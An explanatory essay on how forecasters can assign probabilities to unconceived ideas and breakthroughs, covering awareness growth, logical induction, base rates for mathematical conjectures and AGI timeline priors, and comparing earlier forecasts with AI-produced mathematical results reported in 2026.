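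In their book, Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version of the ratio rule. The ratio between A and B stays the same when two conditions hold:

- the new possibility does not favour A over B, or B over A;
- the probabilities of A and of B, on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true, are the same as before.

They added the second condition because Mahtani's coin case was a counterexample to an earlier draft. The coin case does not meet that condition, so the restricted rule does not apply to it. If heads has probability 0.5 and the lion 0.4, the lion's probability given that Stonehenge does not come up is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, whereas it used to be 0.5.

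Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that this rule follows logically from its own conditions and is not a substantive requirement. A forecaster can use it to check whether keeping the ratios is safe, but must first judge whether the new idea is relevant to the old ones. If the idea of using attention alone came from noticing that attention already accounted for most of the performance of recurrent translation networks, the idea would count against recurrent designs in particular, so the 3:2:1 ratio should change.

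People often learn of new possibilities and receive evidence at the same time. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a way to handle both. For example, a patient gives probability 1/2 to disease A, 1/4 to disease B and 1/4 to disease C. The doctor then explains that C has two variants and that tests have ruled out the second. The patient first splits C's probability between the variants, perhaps giving 1/8 to each, then removes the second variant and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The results are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the first variant of C.

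This method requires the ratio between A and B to stay at 2:1, but the patient can choose how to divide C. Piermont shows that if the evidence overlaps with every old possibility but doesn't fully include any of them, the method allows almost any new probabilities, as long as whatever was impossible before remains impossible. He compares such evidence to a paradigm shift. Some breakthroughs may have this effect on forecasts of later ones, because they change what people think about every other approach.

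Pettigrew reaches a similarly permissive conclusion in a different way. He takes six standard arguments for the usual rule on learning from evidence and applies them to awareness growth, where some permit any change at all and others permit hardly any. He also notes, much as Popper did about knowledge, that people may know their awareness will grow but can't know in advance how. Forecasters can therefore reserve probability for new ideas, but can't plan how each idea will change the rest of their forecast.

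### Unlisted theories in two models

In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) gave explicit probabilities to explanations that nobody has thought of. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has a heavier partner. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find these partners, but it has not.

Dawid and Wells began with two yes-or-no questions: is supersymmetry true at energies that experiments might reach, and are three of the fundamental forces aspects of a single one? The four combinations of answers cover every case, so there is no catch-all at this level. The unknown comes in lower down. For each of several puzzling observations, the model includes the hypothesis that some unconceived theory explains it. For observation E, basic hypothesis H and unconceived explanation U,

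P(E | H) = P(E | H, not U) × (1 − P(U)) + P(E | H, U) × P(U)

One of the observations is that the strengths of the three forces nearly meet when physicists extrapolate them to very high energies. Dawid and Wells put the chance of this at about 1 in 1,000 if neither supersymmetry nor unification is true, and close to 1 if both are. With no allowance for unconceived explanations, the observation favours supersymmetry and unification by about 1,000 to 1. But suppose someone thinks that, if neither is true, there is a 10% chance of an unconceived explanation that would make the observation certain. The chance of the observation if neither is true becomes 0.001 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1, or about 0.101, and the observation favours supersymmetry and unification by only about 10 to 1. If the chance of an unconceived explanation is 1%, the ratio is about 90 to 1.

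Dawid and Wells argue that physicists should choose probabilities for unconceived explanations based on their field's past success at prediction. They model a range of views, from an optimist who is fairly confident that researchers have already found most of the promising approaches to a well-studied problem to a pessimist who doubts it. In their model, the failure to find supersymmetric particles moderately lowers the optimist's confidence in the theory and hardly changes the pessimist's. The inputs are open to dispute because they reflect attitudes to a field's record rather than a count of how often physicists overlooked the right explanation. But leaving out unconceived explanations is also a choice of input, because it sets their probability to zero.

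By contrast, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) does not set aside probability for unlisted theories. The model estimates how strongly the evidence supports consciousness in AI systems, chickens and humans. It calculates a probability under each of 13 views of what consciousness depends on, then averages the results, weighted by experts' ratings of how plausible the views are. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that the true view may be one that nobody has developed. They considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but decided against it because they knew neither what probability to give it nor what it would predict about the systems they were studying. They suggest that general views in the model, such as one based on similarity to animals, may stand in for some of the missing theories.

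Their average is therefore a probability that assumes one of the listed views is true. A reader who doubts this can still put limits on the overall probability. Suppose the listed views give an average probability of 10% that some system is conscious, and the reader gives a 30% chance that an unlisted view is true instead. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × x, where x is the unknown probability that the system is conscious if an unlisted view is true. Since x lies between 0 and 1, the overall probability lies between 7% and 37%.

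Dawid and Wells defined each unconceived theory as an explanation of a particular observation, so they could say what it would predict. Shiller and colleagues had no such definition for Theory X. People who forecast a breakthrough by its effect are in the easier position of Dawid and Wells, because "some unlisted design reaches the target" already specifies what the design will do. They only have to assign it a probability.

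Past surprises can help set that probability. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which people base the catch-all's probability on how often they have overlooked possibilities before. They also mention the statistician Sandy Zabell's work on a related problem, the chance that the next animal caught will belong to a species nobody has seen yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple estimate of this chance, which is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught. If a field's last 20 breakthroughs used 10 kinds of method, and 6 of these kinds appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next breakthrough will use a new kind is 6/20, or 30%. This treats breakthroughs as random draws from a stable population, which they are not, and the answer depends on how finely the forecaster divides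 methods into kinds. But the forecaster can use it as a starting point without any idea of what the new method would be.

### Facts that nobody has proved

De Canson admits that her account has trouble with someone who wrongly believes that novels and poetry are the only possible kinds of book, because that person has no catch-all to split. She attributes the trouble to a much older problem, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The standard rules of probability require people to recognize every logical relation between the statements they consider, which nobody can do.

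The problem is especially awkward in mathematics. Under the standard rules, every logical truth has a probability of 1, and if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So someone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, but the theorem already followed from the axioms in 1985. A coherent forecaster in 1985 would have had to give it a probability of 1, and give a probability of 0 to any conjecture that could be disproved from the axioms.

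Many questions about AI methods are like this. Training a translation network is a long calculation, and its design, training text, random starting values and all other settings together determine how well it will translate. In this sense, the answer to whether the transformer could score at least 26 BLEU was already determined in 2016, but nobody had done the calculation. A forecaster with unlimited reasoning ability could have calculated the answer and would not have needed a probability for it.

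The statistician Leonard Savage discussed the difficulty in 1967 using a bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the rules fully, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. Most people would give any particular digit, such as 7, a 10% chance, which seems reasonable.

Ian Hacking answered Savage the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible for a particular person. Roughly, a statement is possible for you unless you know that it is false, and you can know some facts without knowing everything that follows from them. A mathematician in 1985 could therefore give Fermat's Last Theorem a probability of 90% without breaking any rule. This fits how people think. Mahtani describes a philosopher who considers three propositions for some time before seeing how they are related, then changes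 her probabilities without new evidence. But Hacking's standard gives little help in choosing a probability, and it places very few constraints on people who have worked out very few consequences of their beliefs.

Haim Gaifman proposed a more structured answer in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). In his approach, people apply the rules of probability only to a limited set of statements and the logical relations they can establish with limited reasoning. As they reason further, they can enlarge the set and revise their probabilities.

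A particular 200-digit number that ends in 7 is either prime or not, so under the standard rules its probability of being prime is 1 or 0. But about 1 in 460 numbers of that size is prime, and about 1 in 184 of those that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Someone who knows only the number's size and last digit can reasonably give it a probability of 1/184. If they add up the digits and find that 3 does not divide the number, they should raise this to about 1/123. Each figure is coherent with what the person has worked out so far. The method works well here because mathematicians know how common primes are. For a famous conjecture or a new way to train networks, it is much less clear which cases to compare it with.

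### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, set a standard for beliefs that improve with time. The standard requires that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against the probabilities, which need not be coherent from the start.

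The set-up is an imaginary market in mathematical statements that runs for an endless series of days. Each day is a stage in a calculation, not a calendar day.

1. A program searches for proofs and each day publishes the theorems it has found so far.
2. The market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the price serves as a probability.
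3. Traders, which are also programs, decide what to buy and sell at the day's prices. The time a trader may take on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
4. To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true and false to the statements that the published theorems have not yet ruled out by simple logic.

A trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. The market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

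Suppose the program has published a theorem but the market keeps its price at 0.6. A trader can buy a share every day and gain 0.4 each time without risk, so the trader's profits have no limit. A logical inductor can't allow this, so the theorem's price must approach 1. If the prices of a statement and its negation always added up to 0.9, a trader could buy both every day and gain 0.1 each time. If a price swung between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high.

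Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Their program simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the traders together have almost nothing to gain. They also proved many properties of these prices, including that the price of every statement converges to a limit and that these limits obey the ordinary rules of probability. For statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

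Some of the properties apply before a proof is found. Suppose a fast procedure generates a series of theorems, but their proofs are so long that the program finds them only much later. A trader who notices that the procedure's statements keep turning out true can profit by buying each new one early. Market prices for new statements must therefore eventually be close to 1 long before the program finds their proofs. Similarly, if no fast program can predict certain remote digits of π better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

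These results show that doubting a theorem can be rational. A forecaster can't use them to decide what probability to give an open conjecture today, because almost all of them concern the long run. Anyone could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make a lot of money in that time but not an unlimited amount. Two logical inductors can therefore have completely different prices at any given time. The program is also far too slow to run on questions of real interest.

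A forecaster usually wants to know whether somebody will prove a conjecture by a certain date. Even a good estimate of the probability that the conjecture is true would be only part of the answer.

### Existence and discovery

Nobody can find something that does not exist, so the chance of a discovery by date T is the product of two probabilities:

P(found by T) = P(exists) × P(found by T, given that it exists)

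For a mathematical proof, the first factor is the chance that the statement follows from the accepted axioms. A 1769 conjecture by Leonhard Euler implied that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. Mathematicians could never have proved it, because 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, as L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin reported in 1966. To estimate the chance that somebody will *settle* a conjecture, a forecaster should add the chance of a proof to the chance of a refutation.

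For an AI method, the first factor is the chance that some method achieves the effect within the stated limits. A method that can use unlimited computing power is much more likely to exist than one that must run on 2030 hardware. The second factor is the chance that people find such a method if it exists, which depends on how many of them are looking, how good their tools are and how hard the method is to find. This chance must include approaches that nobody has listed. If known approaches have a 15% chance of being the first to lead to an existing method by 2036, and unlisted ones have a 10% chance, the second factor is 25%.

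The second factor can't exceed 1, so the forecast for any date can't exceed the probability that the method exists. Someone who gives a 90% chance that a method will be discovered by 2100 must give at least a 90% chance that it exists.

The same forecast can also come from very different beliefs. One forecaster gives 80% to a method's existence and 25% to its discovery within ten years if it exists. Another gives 40% and 50%. Both expect a discovery within ten years with a probability of 20%. If ten years pass and nobody has found it, Bayes' rule gives

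P(exists | not found) = P(exists) × (1 − d) / (1 − P(exists) × d)

where d is the chance of finding an existing method in that time. The first forecaster's belief in the method's existence falls from 80% to 75%, because such a search would probably have failed anyway. The second forecaster's falls from 40% to 25%. If each keeps the same d for the next ten years, the first now gives the discovery about 19% and the second 12.5%.

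## How long open problems last, and what base rates predict

A forecaster who doesn't know how a breakthrough will work can still ask how often similar breakthroughs have happened, a frequency called the base rate. Mathematics is a good field for finding base rates because mathematicians publish many open problems as conjectures, which are precise claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They usually know when each conjecture was proposed and, if it has been settled, when that happened.

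AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated a base rate for resolving mathematical conjectures (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when it was resolved, if it had been. In 2020 it rechecked the list and marked every conjecture whose status had changed.

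### From a list of conjectures to a yearly chance

The average time that the solved conjectures took would be misleadingly short, because it leaves out the ones that are still open. AI Impacts instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates S(t), the fraction of conjectures still unsolved t years after somebody proposed them:

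S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all ages tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of conjectures solved at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number known to have been open just before that age.

Suppose a list has five conjectures. Mathematicians solved three of them, at ages 20, 80 and 150, and the other two are still open at ages 50 and 100. One of the five was solved at age 20, so S, the estimated probability that a conjecture stays open past a given age, falls to 4/5. The conjecture that is now 50 years old provides no information about later ages, so only three are left in the calculation at age 80. One of those three was solved at that age, so S falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. At age 150 the only conjecture left in the calculation was solved, so S falls to zero.

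The curve for the real conjectures also reached zero, at 750 years. AI Impacts left that point out when it fitted a formula to the curve, because the fitting method uses logarithms and zero has none. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the other points closely:

S(t) = 2^(−t/117)

According to this formula, an open conjecture has a 0.6% chance of being settled in the next year, a 5.8% chance in the next ten years and a 26% chance in the next fifty. About one conjecture in eight should remain open for 358 years, as Fermat's Last Theorem did.

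An exponential curve implies a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A conjecture that has been open for 200 years would be as likely to be settled next year as one posed last year. This is odd, because mathematicians presumably settle the easier conjectures first, which should make the rate fall as conjectures age. But there are far more mathematicians now than two centuries ago, which should make it rise. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out. If so, the steady rate is partly a coincidence, and a sudden change in how people do mathematics could end it.

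Bergal also warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the rate look too high. But especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make it look too low. Part of the curve also rests on few data points. Bergal's headline rounds the half-life to "about 100 years", which would raise the ten-year chance from 5.8% to 6.7%, a small difference compared with these uncertainties.

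Bergal suggests that the 117-year half-life may help people form a prior, or starting estimate, for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that these resemble problems in mathematics. The resemblance seems weak for problems like the one in machine translation, where researchers built a parallel network that matched Google's recurrent one within a year. The half-life would have given that outcome a 0.6% chance. One success picked with hindsight doesn't disprove a base rate, but the rate seems likely to be higher for problems that many different designs could solve, especially when engineers can test each design in days.

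### Laplace's rule and a forecast from 2021

Forecasters can't count past inventions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way AI Impacts counted solved conjectures, because there are none. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It uses little more than the amount of effort so far, and that effort's lack of success, to estimate when AGI might arrive.

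Davidson starts from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events whose probability is unknown. If there have been s successes in n trials, then

P(success on the next trial) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Its estimate equals the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

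The field of AI dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the start of 2020 researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance that they succeed in the next year. The chance of failing every year until the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82, which simplifies to 65/82, or about 0.8. The chance of AGI by then is therefore about 20%.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule gives any invention a 50% chance on the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) calculates that, at the time of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. With daily instead of yearly trials, the chance for the first year would have been 365/366, or 99.7%.

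Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, q, and how firmly to hold on to it. After n failures,

P(success on the next trial) = v / (v/q + n)

where v is the number of imaginary successes. Laplace's rule is the case where v = 1 and q = 1/2. A larger v makes the estimate fall more slowly. If q is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10.

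Davidson mostly used v = 1 and estimated q from the history of similar projects, including notable mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build. He favoured values of q between 1/1,000 and 1/100 per calendar year. With q = 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2021, after 65 years without success, was 1/365, and the chance by the end of 2036 was 1 − 364/380, or about 4%.

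The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. Davidson tried calendar years, 1% increases in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Under the last definition, a tenfold increase in computing power counts as about 230 trials, whether it takes two years or twenty. Davidson expected both researcher-years and computing power to grow quickly, so defining trials by either one gave a higher probability of AGI by 2036 than using calendar years.

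| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To get a single figure, Davidson initially gave each of the three clocks a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each option had predicted the failures to develop AGI up to 2020. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

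These forecasts date from March 2021. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, and expected readers to adjust for it. In 2022 Epoch AI thought this evidence should lower the near-term forecasts, because AI systems were then far less capable than AGI. That objection is much weaker now. The method avoids Popper's and MacIntyre's difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to say how AGI would work, but it depends heavily on a first-trial chance that nobody can measure. Counting trials by computing power instead of calendar years mattered almost as much, raising the central figure from 4% to 15%.

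### The results of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an unreleased AI model. The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no totals but refers readers to an online repository for the number of problems attempted. Most figures in circulation come from people who went through that repository. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63% of the 372 groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

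The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), refers to "all 372 of these papers", but 372 is the number of groups, and there are 722 papers. A group can contain several papers, as the catalogue in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) shows. One group, for instance, has a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and separate papers on related questions.

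Leech and colleagues write in their summary that the model produced claimed solutions to 372 of the 4,000 problems. By their percentages, though, only about 234 of these were full solutions, while about 100 covered special cases and nearly 40 were some other kind of progress. The rate of full solutions was therefore about 5.9%, and the rate of results of any kind was 9.3%.

At the rate AI Impacts found, 4,000 open problems would yield about 24 solutions in a year and 230 in ten years, so the model produced roughly a decade's worth. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training the model on 28 August and that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. The release came 39 days after training began, a period in which AI Impacts' rate would have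 yielded two or three solutions.

Errors in the proofs can't explain much of this difference. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and the repository carried a warning that some results without a computer-checked version "could have issues". But about 156 of the 372 results (42%) had complete, computer-checked proofs.

### Why the comparison is only rough

The conjectures on Wikipedia are famous, but OpenAI's 4,000 problems probably aren't all famous. Less famous problems may be easier, or may have had less attention. We can check whether this matters by looking only at prominent problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, and Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs of 90 of them (18%) in the release. At the old rate, about three would be solved in a year. Language models made the ranking by comparing problems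 in pairs, so it doesn't represent the consensus of mathematicians. Still, it suggests that the obscurity of some problems doesn't explain the model's success.

Another difference is that AI Impacts measured the rate of solutions over centuries, while OpenAI's model made one pass through problems that had accumulated over a long time. The first pass finds the solutions the model can find, so the same model would probably solve fewer of the remaining problems on a second pass. Its 234 solutions in 39 days are therefore a poor guide to how many it would produce in the next 39.

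The successes were also connected. The release includes a proof that no procedure can decide whether any given equation of a certain type has a solution in fractions, and this proof relies on two other results from the release. More importantly, one model produced all the solutions. If 4,000 problems each had an independent 0.6% chance of being solved per year, the yearly number of solutions would nearly always be between 14 and 34. A better method raises the chances for thousands of problems at once, so the real number can be far outside that range. A forecaster who used the old rate for each problem would have been wrong about hundreds of them for the same reason.

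### Choosing a better clock

A rate per year works only while the effort per year stays roughly the same. If h is the hazard rate per unit of effort and E is the total effort between now and some date, the chance of a solution by that date is

P(solved) = 1 − e^(−hE)

If effort stays constant from year to year, this gives the same forecast as a rate per year. A tenfold increase in effort raises the chance of solving a typical conjecture in a year from 0.6% to 5.8%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 45%.

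Whether forecasters should have used a rate per unit of effort depends on the unit, and hours of work would have been a terrible choice. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Suppose the failed attempts took about as long, an hour of the model's thinking counts as an hour of a mathematician's, and each conjecture on Wikipedia has had one mathematician working on it full-time, for 2,000 hours a year. Those 2,000 hours give a 0.6% chance of success, so three hours give a chance of about 0.0009%. Across 4,000 problems, the expected number of solutions is 0.04. Even if the conjectures received only a hundredth as much attention, the expected number would still be less than 4.

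Under these assumptions the whole project took about 12,000 hours, or six years of work for one person. Each hour of work could now achieve more. A forecaster could allow for this by counting each hour of the model's work as thousands of human hours, but would need to know in advance how good the model would be.

Cost estimates have similar problems. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of each October result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, that comes to between $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, put the total cost of finding solutions to ten problems at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison, writing on 1 August 2026, read this as $2,000 for each problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had failed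 to solve. Without that number, nobody could work out the success rate from the cost.

A rate per attempt would have come closer. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. At that rate, 4,000 problems would have yielded 1,800 successes. The model produced 372 results, including partial ones, so this forecast would have been about five times too high, while the old rate per year was about 90 times too low. The 45% may have come from easier problems or a looser definition of success. A forecaster could use such a rate only after a model that could solve open problems existed.

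Davidson's clock based on computing power is more useful for long-range forecasts because it speeds up when developers build larger systems. But forecasters using it would not have foreseen the sudden change in mathematics. Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier, all AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems. Computing power had grown enormously by then without producing a system that could solve major conjectures. In Davidson's formula, each failure lowers the estimated chance of success on the next trial, so the estimate would have been at its lowest just before the first success. The formula assumes that each trial has the same underlying chance of success, which poorly describes an ability that appears only once systems are good enough.

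A forecaster can allow for such a change without knowing when it will come or how it will work. Suppose that in 2016 someone was forecasting whether a particular conjecture would be settled within ten years. They gave a 10% chance to the arrival of some much more productive way of doing mathematics, and thought that it would settle the conjecture half the time. Otherwise they relied on the old base rate. Their forecast would have been

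0.9 × 5.8% + 0.1 × 50% = 10.2%

Almost half of that probability comes from a method that the forecaster could not have described.

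## Forecasts of mathematical proofs against the results of 2026

Mathematics offers a clean test of whether people can forecast ideas that nobody has had, because mathematicians state their open problems exactly and computers can check the proofs. Before 2026, forecasters had given dates and probabilities for solutions to several of these problems, including the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, by the start of 2026.

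In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function outside one well-understood family has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,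 reports that four checks, one of them with an independently written program, had found no errors by the next day.

The Riemann hypothesis is an especially good test because people chose it beforehand. AI systems can attempt thousands of open problems and will solve some that happen to suit them, so a list of successes drawn up afterwards can make them look more capable than they are. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named this problem in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

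### What the expert panel expected

Some of the most careful forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Every month the institute surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The questions have written resolution criteria, and the institute ties the panellists' pay to their accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

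Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the institute asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert answered 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The two groups' medians for 2030 were almost identical, at 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. Individual forecasters disagreed much more. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave 50% or more.

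Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his own answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started with the fine print. Five specialists would have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay Institute would also have to recognize the solution, and its rules set three conditions:

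- a qualifying outlet has published the solution;
- at least two years have passed since then;
- mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

To count by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to appear by the end of 2025, less than four months after the survey closed. Mayland gave this a 2% probability.

Next he looked for a base rate. He thought that counting one solution in the 25 years since the prizes began was misleading, because most of the problems are much older. He put the average age of the seven problems at roughly 100 years. One has been solved, which makes about one solution per 700 problem-years. At that rate, there would be a 4% chance of solving at least one of the other six within five years. Using the 117-year half-life of Wikipedia's conjectures would give about 16%.

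Mayland went well above both figures, mainly because of a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Hassabis said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes. Mayland also thought very powerful AI was fairly likely by 2040.

Finally, he did a "pre-mortem", imagining that his forecast had failed and looking for the reason. He might have overrated the problems' difficulty for AI because they are hard for people, or he might have believed too much hype. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress, since DeepMind's tools would not get worse. His final answers were 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

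Hassabis was nearly right about the date. The solution came 20 months after his remark, although a rival company published it. LEAP reports that panellists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those with low forecasts generally didn't mention the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

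Even so, LEAP's question for 2030 could still resolve as no. Suppose a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes solution in mid-2027. The two-year wait would end in mid-2029, leaving the institute 18 months to decide. With the Poincaré conjecture, about seven years passed between publication and the award, and a gap that long would last until 2034. A panellist's forecast for 2030 is really a product:

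P(yes by 2030) = P(published by the end of 2028) × P(prize conditions met by the end of 2030, given publication)

A forecast of 20% could be the product of 40% and 50% or of 25% and 80%, and only the first factor in each pair depends on how soon somebody finds a solution. Readers therefore can't treat the panel's median as the probability of a proof.

The rule affects the scores for 2027 even more. Nobody published a solution in time, so the answer for that year will be no. A panellist who foresaw that AI would solve Navier–Stokes in 2026, but overlooked the two-year rule and gave 90% for 2027, would get a poor Brier score of 0.81. Mayland's 2% will score 0.0004. The median expert's 10% suggests that many panellists either missed the rule or didn't apply it strictly.

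### Dates and odds from the crowd

Other forecasts came from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The table lists some of these forecasts in order, with the number of participants where known.

| Date of forecast | Event | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 | Metaculus (182) | 58% |
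| July 2025 | Riemann hypothesis resolved | Metaculus (65) | Median April 2044 |
| July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025–2029 | Manifold (46) | 55% |
| July 2025 | The same event, in a second market | Manifold (53) | 31% |
| November 2025 | Next Millennium problem solved | Metaculus (61) | Median September 2031 |
| November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis solved, in a question on all six problems | Metaculus (21) | December 2059 |
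| December 2025 | AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | Manifold (19) | 13% |
| February 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved by 2028 | Manifold (16) | 25% |
| July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis resolved | Metaculus | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved | Terence Tao | 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis resolved | Metaculus | About 2035 |

The two 2025 Metaculus estimates of when the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved come from different questions. The estimate of 2044, listed beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021), came from a question about the Riemann hypothesis alone. The estimate of 2059, listed beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), came from a smaller group that estimated dates for all six remaining problems. The gap of more than 15 years is therefore a disagreement between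 two small groups and doesn't show that forecasters became more pessimistic during 2025.

A median date can also make a forecast look worse than it was. The 65 people behind the 2044 estimate gave a 25% chance that somebody would resolve the Riemann hypothesis before 19 June 2030. If that 25% is spread evenly over the months until then, the chance of a resolution before 20 November 2026 is about 7%, which is low but not absurd. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) reports finding an estimate of 2035 on Metaculus only days before the announcement. That estimate is harder to excuse. Häggström also notes that Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

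Forecasters' mistake was almost entirely about how soon somebody would prove the Riemann Hypothesis. They were much better at judging whether it was true. In Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 people gave a 92% chance that a resolution by 2100 would be a proof and not a refutation.

The 58% forecast in Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* looks like the best in the table, but whether it was right depends on what "solved" means. If an accepted proof is enough, the forecasters were right to put the probability above 50%. If the Clay Institute's conditions must be met, the answer will be no, because the two-year wait from September 2026 ends in September 2028, after the question's deadline. The 58% also conflicts with Metaculus' later estimate of only a 25% chance that the next Millennium problem would be solved before October 2028.

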